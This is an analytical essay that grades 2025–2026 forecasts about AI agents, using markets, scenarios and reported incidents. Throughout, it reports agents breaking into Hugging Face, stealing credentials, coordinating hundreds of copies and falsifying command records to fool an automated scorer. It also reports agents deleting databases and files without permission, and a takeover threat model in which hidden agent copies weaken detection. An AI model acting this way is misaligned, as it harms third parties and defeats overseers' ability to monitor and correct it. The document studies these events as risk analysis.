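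The rules for counting incidents can be just as awkward when an agent is hijacked. In October three US agencies, including the standards body NIST, published guidance on incidents in AI training and testing. According to TechRadar, the guidance treats an action as instructed if an attacker triggered it by prompt injection. If such an attack made a company's agent wipe the company's records, the loss would be serious but wouldn't count as a control incident under that definition.

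### The known harm in money, data and people

None of the companies has published a cost for any of these intrusions. The only dollar figure in the main reports on Hugging Face is about $400,000 in computing credits, which METR used for its investigation. OpenAI provided the credits for free, so they weren't a loss to Hugging Face.

IBM puts the global average cost of a data breach in 2026 at $4.99 million, according to AI Central. An agent intrusion that cost this much would reach roughly 1/200 of the threshold in a billion-dollar forecast. The Hugging Face attack may have cost more or less than the average. OpenAI's agents reached far into Hugging Face's systems, but they didn't sell the data, demand a ransom or shut the service down, which are common reasons a breach becomes expensive.

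The agents took credentials, private code and private test material from Hugging Face, read non-public government files in Australia and exposed the 53 users' images. California alleges that they also got into a foreign government's databases containing health information. Both this allegation and the Australian finding could be true if the agent entered a system that held such information but did not open the sensitive part.

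No deaths or injuries appear in these accounts. The known harm to people was lost privacy and extra work, including the two weeks Hugging Face's security team reportedly spent on repairs and a volunteer's effort to fend off invented contributors.

### How late the disclosures come

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents and is unrelated to the prediction market Manifold, keeps a list of incidents in which agents did harm that their operators didn't intend. On 30 October the list had 59 incidents, dated from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure as 70 days.

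Some individual delays were longer. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Google took about four months to confirm Gemini's intrusions. The false police tip went undetected for 72 days, so its disclosure delay was at least that long. TechRadar's contributor points out that many companies keep their security logs for only 90 days. A victim that hears about an intrusion after four months may no longer have the evidence to check it.

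If the median delay of 70 days between the start of an incident and its publication holds, only about half of the incidents that began on 25 September are public by 4 December, and a smaller share of those that began in October and November. A low count of published incidents from the autumn would therefore be weak evidence that agents had become safer.

The true median delay is probably above 70 days, because the list can include only disclosed incidents. An August intrusion that a company plans to announce in January would be missing from the October list, despite its long delay. If California's figure is right, OpenAI alone had more incidents than the 59 that Manifold Security found across the whole industry. Only 24% of the published accounts fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version.

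Disclosure delays may be getting shorter. OpenAI disclosed the email scripts within a few weeks, and it has since agreed to give four outside groups access to its internal systems, ITPro reports. Those groups may find incidents that OpenAI's staff missed, which would add old cases to the record as well as new ones.

The largest events are likely to become public sooner than the median suggests, because the victims notice them. Hugging Face announced its intrusion three days after cutting off the agents. But nobody said publicly that OpenAI's agents were responsible until five days after that, and only because OpenAI found the connection. If an agent caused an expensive failure on 31 December 2026, the public might hear about the failure that day but, with a delay of 70 days, would not learn of the agent's role until 11 March 2027.

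## Grading the forecasts of clumsy agents claim by claim

Most of the claims about the agents of 2025 came true, including the central one that agents would be unreliable. The clearest miss was a predicted coding score, and the claim about extreme incidents is in dispute. Forecasters made far fewer gradable claims about 2026, and their forecasts didn't cover most of the damage agents did that year.

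### The AI 2027 team's own grades

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 chapters of its own scenario passage by passage in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It called the passage about agents that are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice "broadly accurate", and added that coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected. It also judged the claim about personal assistants correct. OpenAI's July 2025 announcement of ChatGPT Agent opened with an animation of the agent booking a trip on Expedia, which is close to the scenario's burrito order, and the assistants did struggle to find users. The project gave no failure rate for the agents and no user numbers for the assistants, so both verdicts rest on its judgement.

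For claims with numbers, the team calculated a pace of progress, which is 1 if a measure rose as fast as predicted and 0.5 if it rose half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. A simple average of the 15 predictions would have been 0.75, but seven of them were about computing power, so the team averaged within categories first. The 0.65 doesn't mean that 65% of the claims were right, and little of the data behind it measures how often agents bungle errands.

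### Verdicts for 2025

The scenario was most clearly wrong about SWE-bench Verified, the set of real programming problems. The team predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain, and was 80.9% at the end of the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The forecast of 65% for OSWorld, the test of basic computer tasks, was only slightly too high. A commenter on *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* found a best score of 60% on 4 August 2025. By the end of the year it had reached 72.6%.

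The team suggests that coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected, which is odd because the score fell furthest short on coding. If the team is right, the test is a poor guide to ordinary programming work.

The claim that coding agents would make substantial changes by themselves holds up better. By September 2025 Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months, though the team doubted that many people were giving it instructions through Slack or Teams. Whether such agents saved time is less certain. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had doubled their coding speed, but they were judging their own work with their employer's product. The average slowdown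 in METR's trial doesn't refute the scenario's claim, which was only that agents would "sometimes" save hours or days.

Whether coding counts as a narrow use matters less than it seems in grading Marcus's prediction that agents would be far from reliable. At the end of 2025 the best system still failed about one in five problems on SWE-bench Verified, so agents weren't dependable at coding either. A grader who took "reliable" to mean "useful most of the time" would judge him more harshly.

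The hardest claim to grade is that by late 2025 deployed AIs would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The team named a possible counterexample from July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts on X. The team accepted that this was as extreme as the earlier incidents but was unsure whether it counted, because the claim excludes behaviour that users deliberately prompt, and users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour but not all of it. The incident also happened before late 2025, the period the claim covers. But "no longer" implies that developers had already solved the problem, which is hard to believe when Grok had posted this only a few months earlier.

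Kiro's 13-hour outage at Amazon in December 2025 falls in the right months, but the press reported it only in February 2026, and the team's grading doesn't mention it. The outage may well have cost more than anything Bing's chatbot did, though few people would find it as disturbing. "Partly right" seems fair for the claim as a whole, though a strict grader could call it wrong.

The scenario did well on hacking. The team forecast a score of 85% on Cybench for early 2026, and the best score had already reached 82% by the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 among 421 survey respondents was 62%.

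| Claim about 2025 | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants struggle to get widespread use | Right | The team's judgement, without user numbers |
| 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Nearly right on OSWorld, wrong on SWE-bench | 60% in early August; 74.5% |
| Coding agents make substantial changes by themselves | Right | Claude Code's growth; time savings unproven |
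| Agents are unreliable, and funny failures are common | Right | Operator's eggs, Replit's database |
| The best performance costs hundreds of dollars a month | Right, but already true in April 2025 | Plans at $200 and $500 |
| No unprompted incident as extreme as those of 2023–2024 | Partly right | "MechaHitler" in July; Kiro in December |
| The leading model is a good hacker | Right | 82% on Cybench |
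| Marcus: agents are far from reliable | Right | About one in five coding problems failed |

### Verdicts for 2026

Incidents published since February, such as an agent wiping a database in April 2026, change almost none of these grades, because the claims are about mid-2025. They matter more for the scenario's description of 2026, in which the agents on sale are more reliable than before but still resemble a scatterbrained employee and are bad at long tasks, such as beating an unfamiliar video game.

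That description has proved accurate. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red for the first time in May, after about 112,000 steps. The game is familiar, since it is thirty years old and people have written a great deal about it.

In November William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. While he was at lunch, it deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus, though Dropbox still had the files (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*).

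Agents sold very well despite their uneven abilities. In the comments on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, Kokotajlo pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had overtaken the scenario's forecast. The blog's author replied that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together was still low for models with such high test scores. He took the low revenue as a sign that the models' abilities were uneven and that businesses had trouble fitting them into their work.

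Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third forecaster revised the grades that August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed, up from 65%, but part of the rise may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the coding miss. They called the early-2026 chapter "very on-point" and the mid-2026 chapter "more of a miss", partly because China had not pooled its AI research.

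In the scenario, the leading company also reaches a security standard called SL3 by mid-2026, meaning it can keep out criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The three forecasters doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic met that standard, because neither was yet secure against current AI agents, though they added that the models' weights alone might be better protected. Of the claims in the 2026 chapters, this one comes closest to being refuted by the year's intrusions.

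In July OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without a person's help, which also resolved the team's uncertainty in February about how well AIs could hack on their own. The agents broke into servers and used outside systems as a base, two of the abilities the scenario gives Agent-2 in January 2027. But no published account describes a model installing a copy of itself elsewhere, and Hugging Face cut the agents off within days.

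Patel is on course to be right that no agent will reliably pass the "Go do my taxes" test by the end of 2026. Preparing a tax return is much harder for an agent than handling page numbers. Baude's lost notes are one case and can't establish a failure rate, but an agent would need a track record before anyone could call it reliable, and only 27 days remain to build one.

| Claim about 2026 or later | Verdict on 4 December 2026 | Evidence |
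|---|---|---|
| Agents on sale are more reliable but scatterbrained, and bad at long tasks | Right | Pokémon Red only in May; Baude's notes |
| The leading company reaches SL3 security by mid-2026 | Wrong, on the team's own reading | OpenAI and Anthropic not secure against current agents |
| An agent might survive and replicate if it escaped (January 2027) | Not yet due | Break-ins, but no known self-copying |
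| Patel: no reliable "Go do my taxes" agent by the end of 2026 | Probably right | No such agent has a track record |
| Gartner: 40% of business applications have task-specific agents by the end of 2026 | Untestable so far | No independent count |
| Gartner: companies cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 | Not yet due | A year remains |
| Karpathy: about a decade until agents can stand in for an employee | Not yet due | Deadline around 2035 |

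### Unreliable agents and harmless agents

"Unreliable" describes how often agents fail, but whether a failure does harm depends largely on what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo the result. Baude's agent and the one at PocketOS made much the same mistake by deleting files unrelated to the job. Baude got his files back, but PocketOS lost some of its data permanently.

The deleted season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show, falls somewhere in between. The raw footage survived, so the producers can cut the season again, but the work will take months and involve hundreds of people. The broadcast has moved from 22 November to 2027, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The agent's role is uncertain. Tom's Hardware reported that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and that the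 backup system had also failed.

According to RIAMO's Russian news report *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, 137 of the 344 company cases in Cyera's count (40%) involved real damage. That matches the total of four groups that Halamish and Tokarev list: deletions, disruptions, hidden errors and financial harm. The share must be far lower among all failures, published or not.

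RIAMO also reports that the agents almost always had access to a command line or a code store and didn't ask before running dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that requiring a person to approve every irreversible action would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The scenario's personal assistants did ask users to confirm purchases, but its coding agents worked more freely, and most of the real damage came from agents with that kind of freedom.

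*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) used the agent's apology to PocketOS as a punchline in its headline, but the loss was serious. Anyone who took "unreliable" to mean "harmless" was wrong by April 2026 at the latest, at least about losses the size of PocketOS's.

### Skill and clumsiness in the 2026 intrusions

A better argument for expecting little harm was that agents too clumsy to finish an errand are too clumsy to break into anything. One way to test this is to consider whether a weaker agent would have done the same damage. A weaker agent might have caused the deletion at PocketOS, because it came from a wrong guess about a storage volume. It almost certainly wouldn't have done the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents had to get through a technology company's defences, use stolen credentials and coordinate hundreds of copies of themselves.

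Yet the agents broke into a company because they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject their answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. In Anthropic's tests, Claude models mistook real systems for simulated ones, and Google's Gemini attacked a real company instead of a fictional one. In all these cases the agents hacked skillfully but understood their situation poorly, though the people who set up the tests at Anthropic and Google caused much of the confusion.

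The blog Planned Obsolescence published an investigator's account of the attack, and one reader's explanation was that the system is trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator can become useful ways to do that. In the scenario, the leading model shows a mild version of this behaviour when it hides a failure in rigged demonstrations. The July agents pursued a similar aim through another company's servers.

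Another reader, commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had complained that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned (has the goals its makers intended) until something goes seriously wrong. The July attack was such a case, and it supports the worry of the scenario's safety team that good behaviour in training might be shallow.

Unreliability is also less of an obstacle in hacking than in errands. A customer wants nearly every errand to succeed, but an intruder needs only one attempt to work. If each of 700 agents had just a 1% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99^700, or 99.9%. (Real attempts weren't independent, since the agents shared what they found, but sharing presumably helped them.)

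It was therefore reasonable around the end of 2024, when the best Cybench score was 35%, to infer that clumsy agents would be harmless. A year later the best score was 82%, while the best agents still failed more than a quarter of OSWorld's basic tasks. Forecasters who expected clumsy agents to stay out of other people's systems were wrong. The narrower forecast that clumsy agents wouldn't cause enormous losses hasn't been refuted, because nobody has publicly reported such a loss.

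### What a scenario leaves out

No agent causes an accident in the scenario's chapters on 2026. Lifland explained why this omission may not be an error in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, and the story will be too ordinary. He said the team had tried to avoid this, but "probably we didn't go enough in that direction".

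If the months are independent, a 3% monthly chance gives a 1 − 0.97^21, or about 47%, chance of at least one such event over the 21 months from April 2025 to December 2026. A story without the event is therefore still slightly more likely to be right than one with it. The 3% was an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. A monthly chance of 1% gives 19%, and 5% gives 66%. A scenario also covers many subjects. With three unrelated kinds of strange event at 3% a month each, the chance of at least one is 85%, even though the best guess for each kind is still that it won't happen.

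The same arithmetic applies to the 34% chance that Manifold's traders gave in April 2025 to a billion-dollar AI disaster by the end of 2026. Spread evenly, that is about 2% a month. Someone who agreed with the traders and wrote down the most likely events month by month would have left the disaster out. The scenario's omission of a disaster is consistent with a 34% chance as well as a 1% chance, so it can't be scored against the probability forecasts.

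Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, objected more broadly that the team had vividly described one nightmare and offered "no serious analysis of alternative scenarios at all". By that standard, the scenario should get neither credit nor blame for what it leaves out.

A grader can still score the team on the overall number of crazy things in the story. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that each detail was unlikely but that the overall number was meant to be reasonable, and Lifland agreed that this was "pretty right". By that measure, the 2026 chapters are too calm, because they contain no counterpart to PocketOS, let alone to 700 agents attacking an outside company.

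Others noticed the gap at the time. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, forecast worse information security than the scenario did and "more rogue agents". Its author expected these agents by August 2027, so he probably thought there was more time.

The story's omission of an accident can't be tested. Lifland gave a practical reason for leaving such events out: any strange event gives critics a specific claim to attack, and that exact event is probably very unlikely. The team could have avoided this problem by publishing, alongside the story, a probability for agent accidents of any kind.

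## Scoring the forecasts of serious damage

No event up to 4 December 2026 clearly meets the criteria of any forecast that set its threshold at $100 million or more. Two events in 2026 killed more than 100 people or cost more than $1 billion, but the evidence that AI caused either of them is weak. Where agents plainly caused the harm, the known losses were far below $100 million. If nothing changes by the end of the year, the forecasters who gave low odds will score better, though one quiet period is weak evidence that they judged the risk well.

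### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the US and Iran, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A UN mission later reported 157 deaths. Manifold's billion-dollar market values each death at $10 million, so even the lower figure comes to $1.57 billion.

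It is much less clear that AI caused the strike. American planners were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines satellite images with other intelligence, and Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets. One of the market's examples of a qualifying event is an unintended strike by AI-led military hardware that wouldn't have happened under manual direction.

The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry. Officials described it to Bloomberg, listing outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

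But the mistake predated the software. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that in 2019 an analyst noticed that the former military site had changed, and recorded the change in a tool that had no link to the official target database. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials who thought the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades. He adds that an internet search could have revealed the school.

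The case for blaming AI therefore depends on speed. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and a slower campaign might have left time to check this target. But planners working by hand from the same database would probably also have identified it as a military site. On present evidence, the strike doesn't meet the market's criterion, because nobody has shown that it wouldn't have happened without AI.

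A full Pentagon report could change that. If the market's creator considered the case borderline, the 2026 question might resolve as N/A, which would give no score, or at 50%, the fallback the creator once suggested. Even a clear yes wouldn't show that an agent had caused a disaster, because people approved the targets and fired the missile.

The strike is a weaker candidate under Metaculus's question, which requires a malfunction, because software that ranks a wrongly labelled site as a military target may be working as its makers intended. Manifold's market on loss of control excludes systems that operate as designed, even if they cause harm.

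### The November ground stop

On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights across the United States for nearly five hours after a communications failure disrupted radar and radio at 17 of its 22 en route control centres. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the cost to travellers at more than $1.9 billion, much of it the value of lost time (Mathews, 2026, *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion*).

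Three days later, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on Fox News that he believed "super intelligence" was behind that week's outages, which had also hit Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. He cited a technology contact he wouldn't name. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Gary Marcus shared the contact's intuition and doubted that the organisations were being fully candid. Neither Mullin nor Marcus offered technical evidence.

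Investigators have focused on a router that a contractor, L3Harris, installed at an FAA radio site in Arkansas. The router set off about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026), though nobody has yet established why. The FAA was expanding an AI tool for managing traffic, but officials and the tool's developer said it had played no part. Microsoft ruled out AI agents in its own outage, and Chase blamed a software bug.

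The ground stop therefore did enough financial damage to count, but it does not meet the market's requirement on cause. Even if investigators found that an AI had written the router's settings, the market might still resolve to no, because its creator is reluctant to blame an AI for work that a person checked and submitted. Adding the three outages together would not strengthen the case, because the market counts single events and Mullin himself called these "individually unrelated".

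### Harm that agents clearly caused

The July attack on Hugging Face has the opposite weakness, since agents caused it but it has no published cost. The title of Manifold's question sets the damage threshold at $1 billion or 100 lives. Hugging Face did lose private code and data, which fits one of the question's examples, an AI-led cyberattack that causes "a significant leak." That example doesn't repeat the threshold, but it makes little sense to exempt it.

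The $100 million threshold is closer, but still far off. IBM puts the average cost of a data breach at about $5 million, so the attack would have to cost twenty times the average to qualify.

In May, an attack on RubyGems, a registry of software packages, involved hundreds of packages and forced the registry to suspend new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked it to a swarm of OpenAI agents, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), and OpenAI said it was investigating. The suspension was a nuisance, far below any of these thresholds.

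Amazon's shopping outage in March might have cost more than either attack. Amazon says the one incident under review that involved AI tools began when an engineer followed an AI's bad advice. Manifold's market on companies damaged by their own agents excludes that case because it requires the agent itself to take the harmful action.

| Event | AI disaster costing $1 billion or 100 lives (Manifold) | AI malfunction costing $1 billion or 100 lives (Metaculus) | Loss of control above $100 million (Manifold) | Large company badly damaged by its own agent (Manifold) |
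|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab school strike | Enough deaths; AI's role disputed | Enough deaths; no malfunction shown | System may have worked as designed | Not damage to a company |
| November ground stop | Enough money; no evidence of AI | Enough money; no evidence of AI | No evidence of AI | No evidence of an agent |
| Hugging Face attack | Agents caused it; no published cost | Agents caused it; no published cost | Control lost; no published cost | The agents belonged to another company |
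| Amazon outage, March | A person acted, by Amazon's account | A person acted, by Amazon's account | A person acted, by Amazon's account | Excluded, by Amazon's account |
| PocketOS deletion | Agent caused it; loss too small | Loss too small; possible negligence | Loss too small | Company too small |

### The Brier scores

The Brier score for a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%, so a useful forecaster should average less than that.

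The 34% price of July 2025 scores 0.34² = 0.116 if no qualifying event occurs by the end of 2026, and (0.34 − 1)² = 0.436 if one does. The table adds a hypothetical sceptic who gave 5%, because no one who expected clumsy agents published a probability for such a disaster.

| Forecast | Probability | Score if no event | Score if event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billion-dollar market, July 2025, for the period to the end of 2026 | 34% | 0.116 | 0.436 |
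| The same market, October 2025 | 25% | 0.063 | 0.563 |
| Invented sceptic | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.903 |
| Loss of control above $100 million, May 2026 | 25% | 0.063 | 0.563 |
| Large company damaged by its own agent, April 2026 | 21% | 0.044 | 0.624 |

The sceptic beats the July traders by 0.113 if no disaster happens, but would trail them by 0.467, about four times as much, if one did. Over many similar questions, the sceptic would have the better average only if disasters happened in fewer than 19.5% of them, the midpoint between the sceptic's forecast of 5% and the traders' 34%.

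The Brier score also discourages forecasters from misstating their beliefs. If a trader believed 34% but announced 5%, hoping for a quiet year, the trader's expected score would worsen from 0.22 to 0.31 by their own estimate. However, the score barely separates low probabilities from one another. If no disaster occurs, a 5% forecast scores 0.0025 and a 1% forecast scores 0.0001, although the first forecaster thought a disaster was five times as likely.

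October's score looks much better than July's partly because the October traders had already seen most of 2025 pass without a disaster. Leaving out 2025 makes the comparison fairer. Manifold's prices implied a chance for 2026 alone of about 22% in July (0.19 / 0.85) and about 18% in October. If 2026 ends without an event, these forecasts score 0.050 and 0.034, so the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.053 to 0.016.

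At a constant risk of 22% a year, the chance of a qualifying event in the 27 days left this year is about 2%. One may also have already happened without being disclosed. The October price predates the Minab strike and the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't reflect how traders interpreted them.

The forecasts that cover only 2025 have reached their deadline. No known event that year met the billion-dollar criteria, so the public evidence supports an answer of No, and the July price of 15% scores 0.023. The 38% chance of a serious incident from a misaligned agent would score 0.144 if that answer is also No. An agent erased a live database at Replit in July 2025, but the rules required proof that it had acted maliciously in pursuit of its own goals, and there was none.

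The 19% forecast of a large-scale cyberattack in 2025, with generative AI playing an important causal role, is harder to score. The most likely candidate is the spying campaign against about thirty organisations in which Claude Code did most of the work, so the AI's role was surely important. A judge who considered thirty targets large-scale would score the forecast at 0.656, whereas one who looked at the few successful break-ins might decide the attack was too small to count and score it at 0.036. Neither score deserves much weight because there were only three forecasters.

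### How little one quiet period proves

If someone trusts the 34% forecaster and the 5% forecaster equally before the period begins, and then no disaster happens, their trust should shift toward the second. The first forecaster gave that outcome 66% and the second gave it 95%. Trust in the first therefore falls from 50% to 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.95), or 41%, and trust in the second rises to 59%.

Before the quiet period, this person would have averaged the two forecasts and put the probability of a disaster at 19.5%. If the next period is just as long and both forecasters repeat their numbers, the estimate becomes 0.41 × 34% + 0.59 × 5%, or about 17%. A company or government would have little reason to change how much it plans to spend on preventing such a disaster.

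About eight periods in a row without a disaster would raise trust in the 5% forecaster from 50% to 95%. If each lasted as long as the first, which runs about a year and a half from July 2025 to the end of 2026, that would take roughly twelve years. This assumes that the periods are independent and the risk is constant, which is unlikely when the agents change every few months. One disaster in the first period would raise trust in the 34% forecaster from 50% to 87%.

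Adding more markets doesn't solve the problem. In a quiet year, the markets on a billion-dollar disaster, a loss of control and a company damaged by its own agent would probably all resolve No for the same reason. A sceptic's three good scores would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Forecasts made in words

Forrester's prediction that an agent deployment would cause a public breach and dismissals in 2026 needs two verdicts. The claim about a breach is right if "breach" includes the loss of data. Forrester's explanation of the prediction groups data breaches with damage to the "integrity or availability" of sensitive data, and PocketOS' customers certainly couldn't reach their bookings after an agent wiped the database in April. (Mallett's report of the case wrongly calls Anthropic the operator of Cursor, the coding agent involved, but that doesn't affect the verdict.)

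If "breach" means that outsiders saw private data, Forrester is probably right, but the public evidence is thinner. Some of the best-documented exposures of 2026, including the 53 users' images, came from OpenAI's own agents rather than a customer's deployment. Halamish and Tokarev list 22 cases of exposed data, but their records go back to 2023 and some cases may have had ordinary causes.

The claim about dismissals is unconfirmed, as nobody appears to have reported that a company dismissed staff over a breach caused by an agent. Forrester joined the two claims with "and", so its full prediction isn't yet right. If Forrester's "will" meant a 90% probability, the full prediction would score 0.81 without a dismissal.

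In April 2025, MIRI's "Thoughts on AI 2027" correctly forecast "more rogue agents" than the scenario did. The scenario has no rogue agents at large in 2026, but in reality hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Axios report put the number of incidents across the industry in the tens of thousands. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, repeats that figure and notes that most of the incidents aren't known to have caused real-world harm. The total may include many trivial cases, but a few serious ones are enough to make the forecast right.

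The review's details are less accurate. Its author expected agents to be trying to escape their datacentres by August 2027, but OpenAI's agents got out more than a year earlier. He also thought hardly anyone except alignment researchers would care, but California sued OpenAI, and two senators announced a bill on 1 October that could make companies civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack something. The clumsy agents he imagined living on the internet by flattery and begging haven't appeared, but he didn't expect them until August 2027.

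He was perhaps more perceptive about warnings. He predicted that late 2027 would bring many alarms, all so ambiguous that people in power would learn to ignore them. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm revealed that its agents were communicating without authorisation. But this was a single decision by on-call staff, so it doesn't yet confirm a forecast about leaders.

Ånestrand's story of 100,000 rogue AIs operating by November 2026 was wrong, as far as anyone knows. In the story, the AIs copy themselves between servers, which requires the model's weights. In September, 14 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* (2026) gave a 7% chance that somebody would confirm that the Hugging Face swarm had stolen OpenAI's weights. They may have thought a theft somewhat more likely than that, since one could stay unconfirmed.

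Toews expected a real but mostly harmless safety incident in 2025. An incident of that kind came in July 2026, with the attack that OpenAI later called a warning shot. Willison's forecast of a disaster for coding agents runs until January 2027. No known attack matches the self-spreading worm he described as the worst case.

### What could spoil the scores

An agent might already have caused a qualifying disaster that the public doesn't know about or hasn't linked to an agent. Graders can allow for this by keeping the scores provisional into 2027, since published incidents took a median of 70 days to become public. This won't help with the markets on loss of control and damaged companies, which depend on evidence available by about the end of 2026. If one of those markets resolved No too early, a grader should report the official result but also score the forecast on what really happened.

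An unpublished cost may still be large, and outsiders often estimate such losses themselves. Within a week of the ground stop, several firms had published estimates, which differed widely. The brokerage Bernstein expected the four largest American airlines to lose about $345 million before tax, according to The Business Times' *Top four US airlines could face US$345 million hit*. The investment firm Raymond James put the losses of nine American and Canadian airlines above $1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Airlines Expected To Lose $1B From FAA Nationwide Grounding*.

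The airlines' losses are also separate from the $1.9 billion that travellers lost. If an agent had caused the ground stop, a judge would have found that the damage met the threshold if they counted travellers' lost time, but not if they counted only Bernstein's figure. We can therefore rely on outside estimates to show a loss of several billion dollars, but not to settle a case near the threshold.

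Manifold's market had few traders, and its price didn't move between April and July 2025, so scoring it on both dates would count the same opinion twice. The price shouldn't be treated as the view of everyone who worried about agents, but the score is valid for the price itself, which was public, dated and specific. Metaculus had about twice as many forecasters for its malfunction question, but their forecasts of 75% and 80% can't be scored against a No outcome until the end of 2031.

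The treatment of negligence could matter more than the number of forecasters. *Probability of AI caused disaster* compares questions on Manifold and Metaculus, including their resolution criteria, which could resolve a larger version of the PocketOS case differently. Suppose an agent deleted a bank's records because the bank had left it a password with excessive permissions, and the loss came to $2 billion. The Manifold question's creator would probably resolve it Yes, because the agent did something unintended and poor supervision is no excuse. A Metaculus judge could blame the bank's negligence and resolve it No. Neither rule is wrong, but a No on Metaculus wouldn't show that agents were safe to use in banks.

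A threshold in money or deaths also gives the Hugging Face attack no weight. The 34% forecast scores 0.116 both in a year when 700 agents break into a company and in a year when agents only make harmless mistakes, such as buying expensive eggs. That score is right because the traders were betting on losses, not on alarming behaviour. The attack is still useful for estimating what may happen next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). That range starts in March 2027, so the absence of such an attack by December won't count against his warning.

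## How forecasters read the record afterwards

The events of summer 2026 led to two notable public admissions of error. One came from an investigator who already worried about AI, and the other from two academics who had expected people to keep AI under control. All three became more concerned. Most other commentators thought the attack on Hugging Face had proved them right, although they had held very different views.

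### What surprised an investigator

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher and one of the three people who investigated the attack, later listed what she had got wrong at the start in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had created several helpers. Instead, about 1,200 agents had organised themselves through several message boards. She had also thought that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test.

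The agents' behavior surprised her too. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that some agents volunteered to end their own runs early so the others could learn from the result. An agent that pursued only its own score would have no reason to do this. Agents also falsified their command records to fool the automatic scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records.

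Half a year earlier, a typical case of cheating was one agent editing the tests it was supposed to pass. Compared with that, Cotra wrote, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her impression of how far behaviour had moved, not a probability of takeover, and she gave no scale that others could use to measure it.

The takeover she has in mind would begin inside an AI company. Agents would set up copies of themselves that kept running without the staff's knowledge, recruit newer and more capable models, and weaken the systems meant to detect them, until they controlled the development of later AI. She thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. That forecast is hard to check, because agents could have the ability without using it.

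Cotra called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last. The agents had focused on fooling a scorer and made little effort to hide from people. She thought they could easily have hidden better, and that the warning would then have been less clear.

Others drew similar conclusions from METR's report. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was most troubled by the cooperation, because he fears that AI systems coordinate better than people and act much faster. Patel said the public evidence didn't rule out hidden copies still running inside OpenAI, or even a theft of the models' weights. He doubted that either had happened, because "we'd see the fires from space by now". That is weak reassurance, since a hidden copy waiting for an opportunity wouldn't yet have caused visible damage.

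### The older argument about goals

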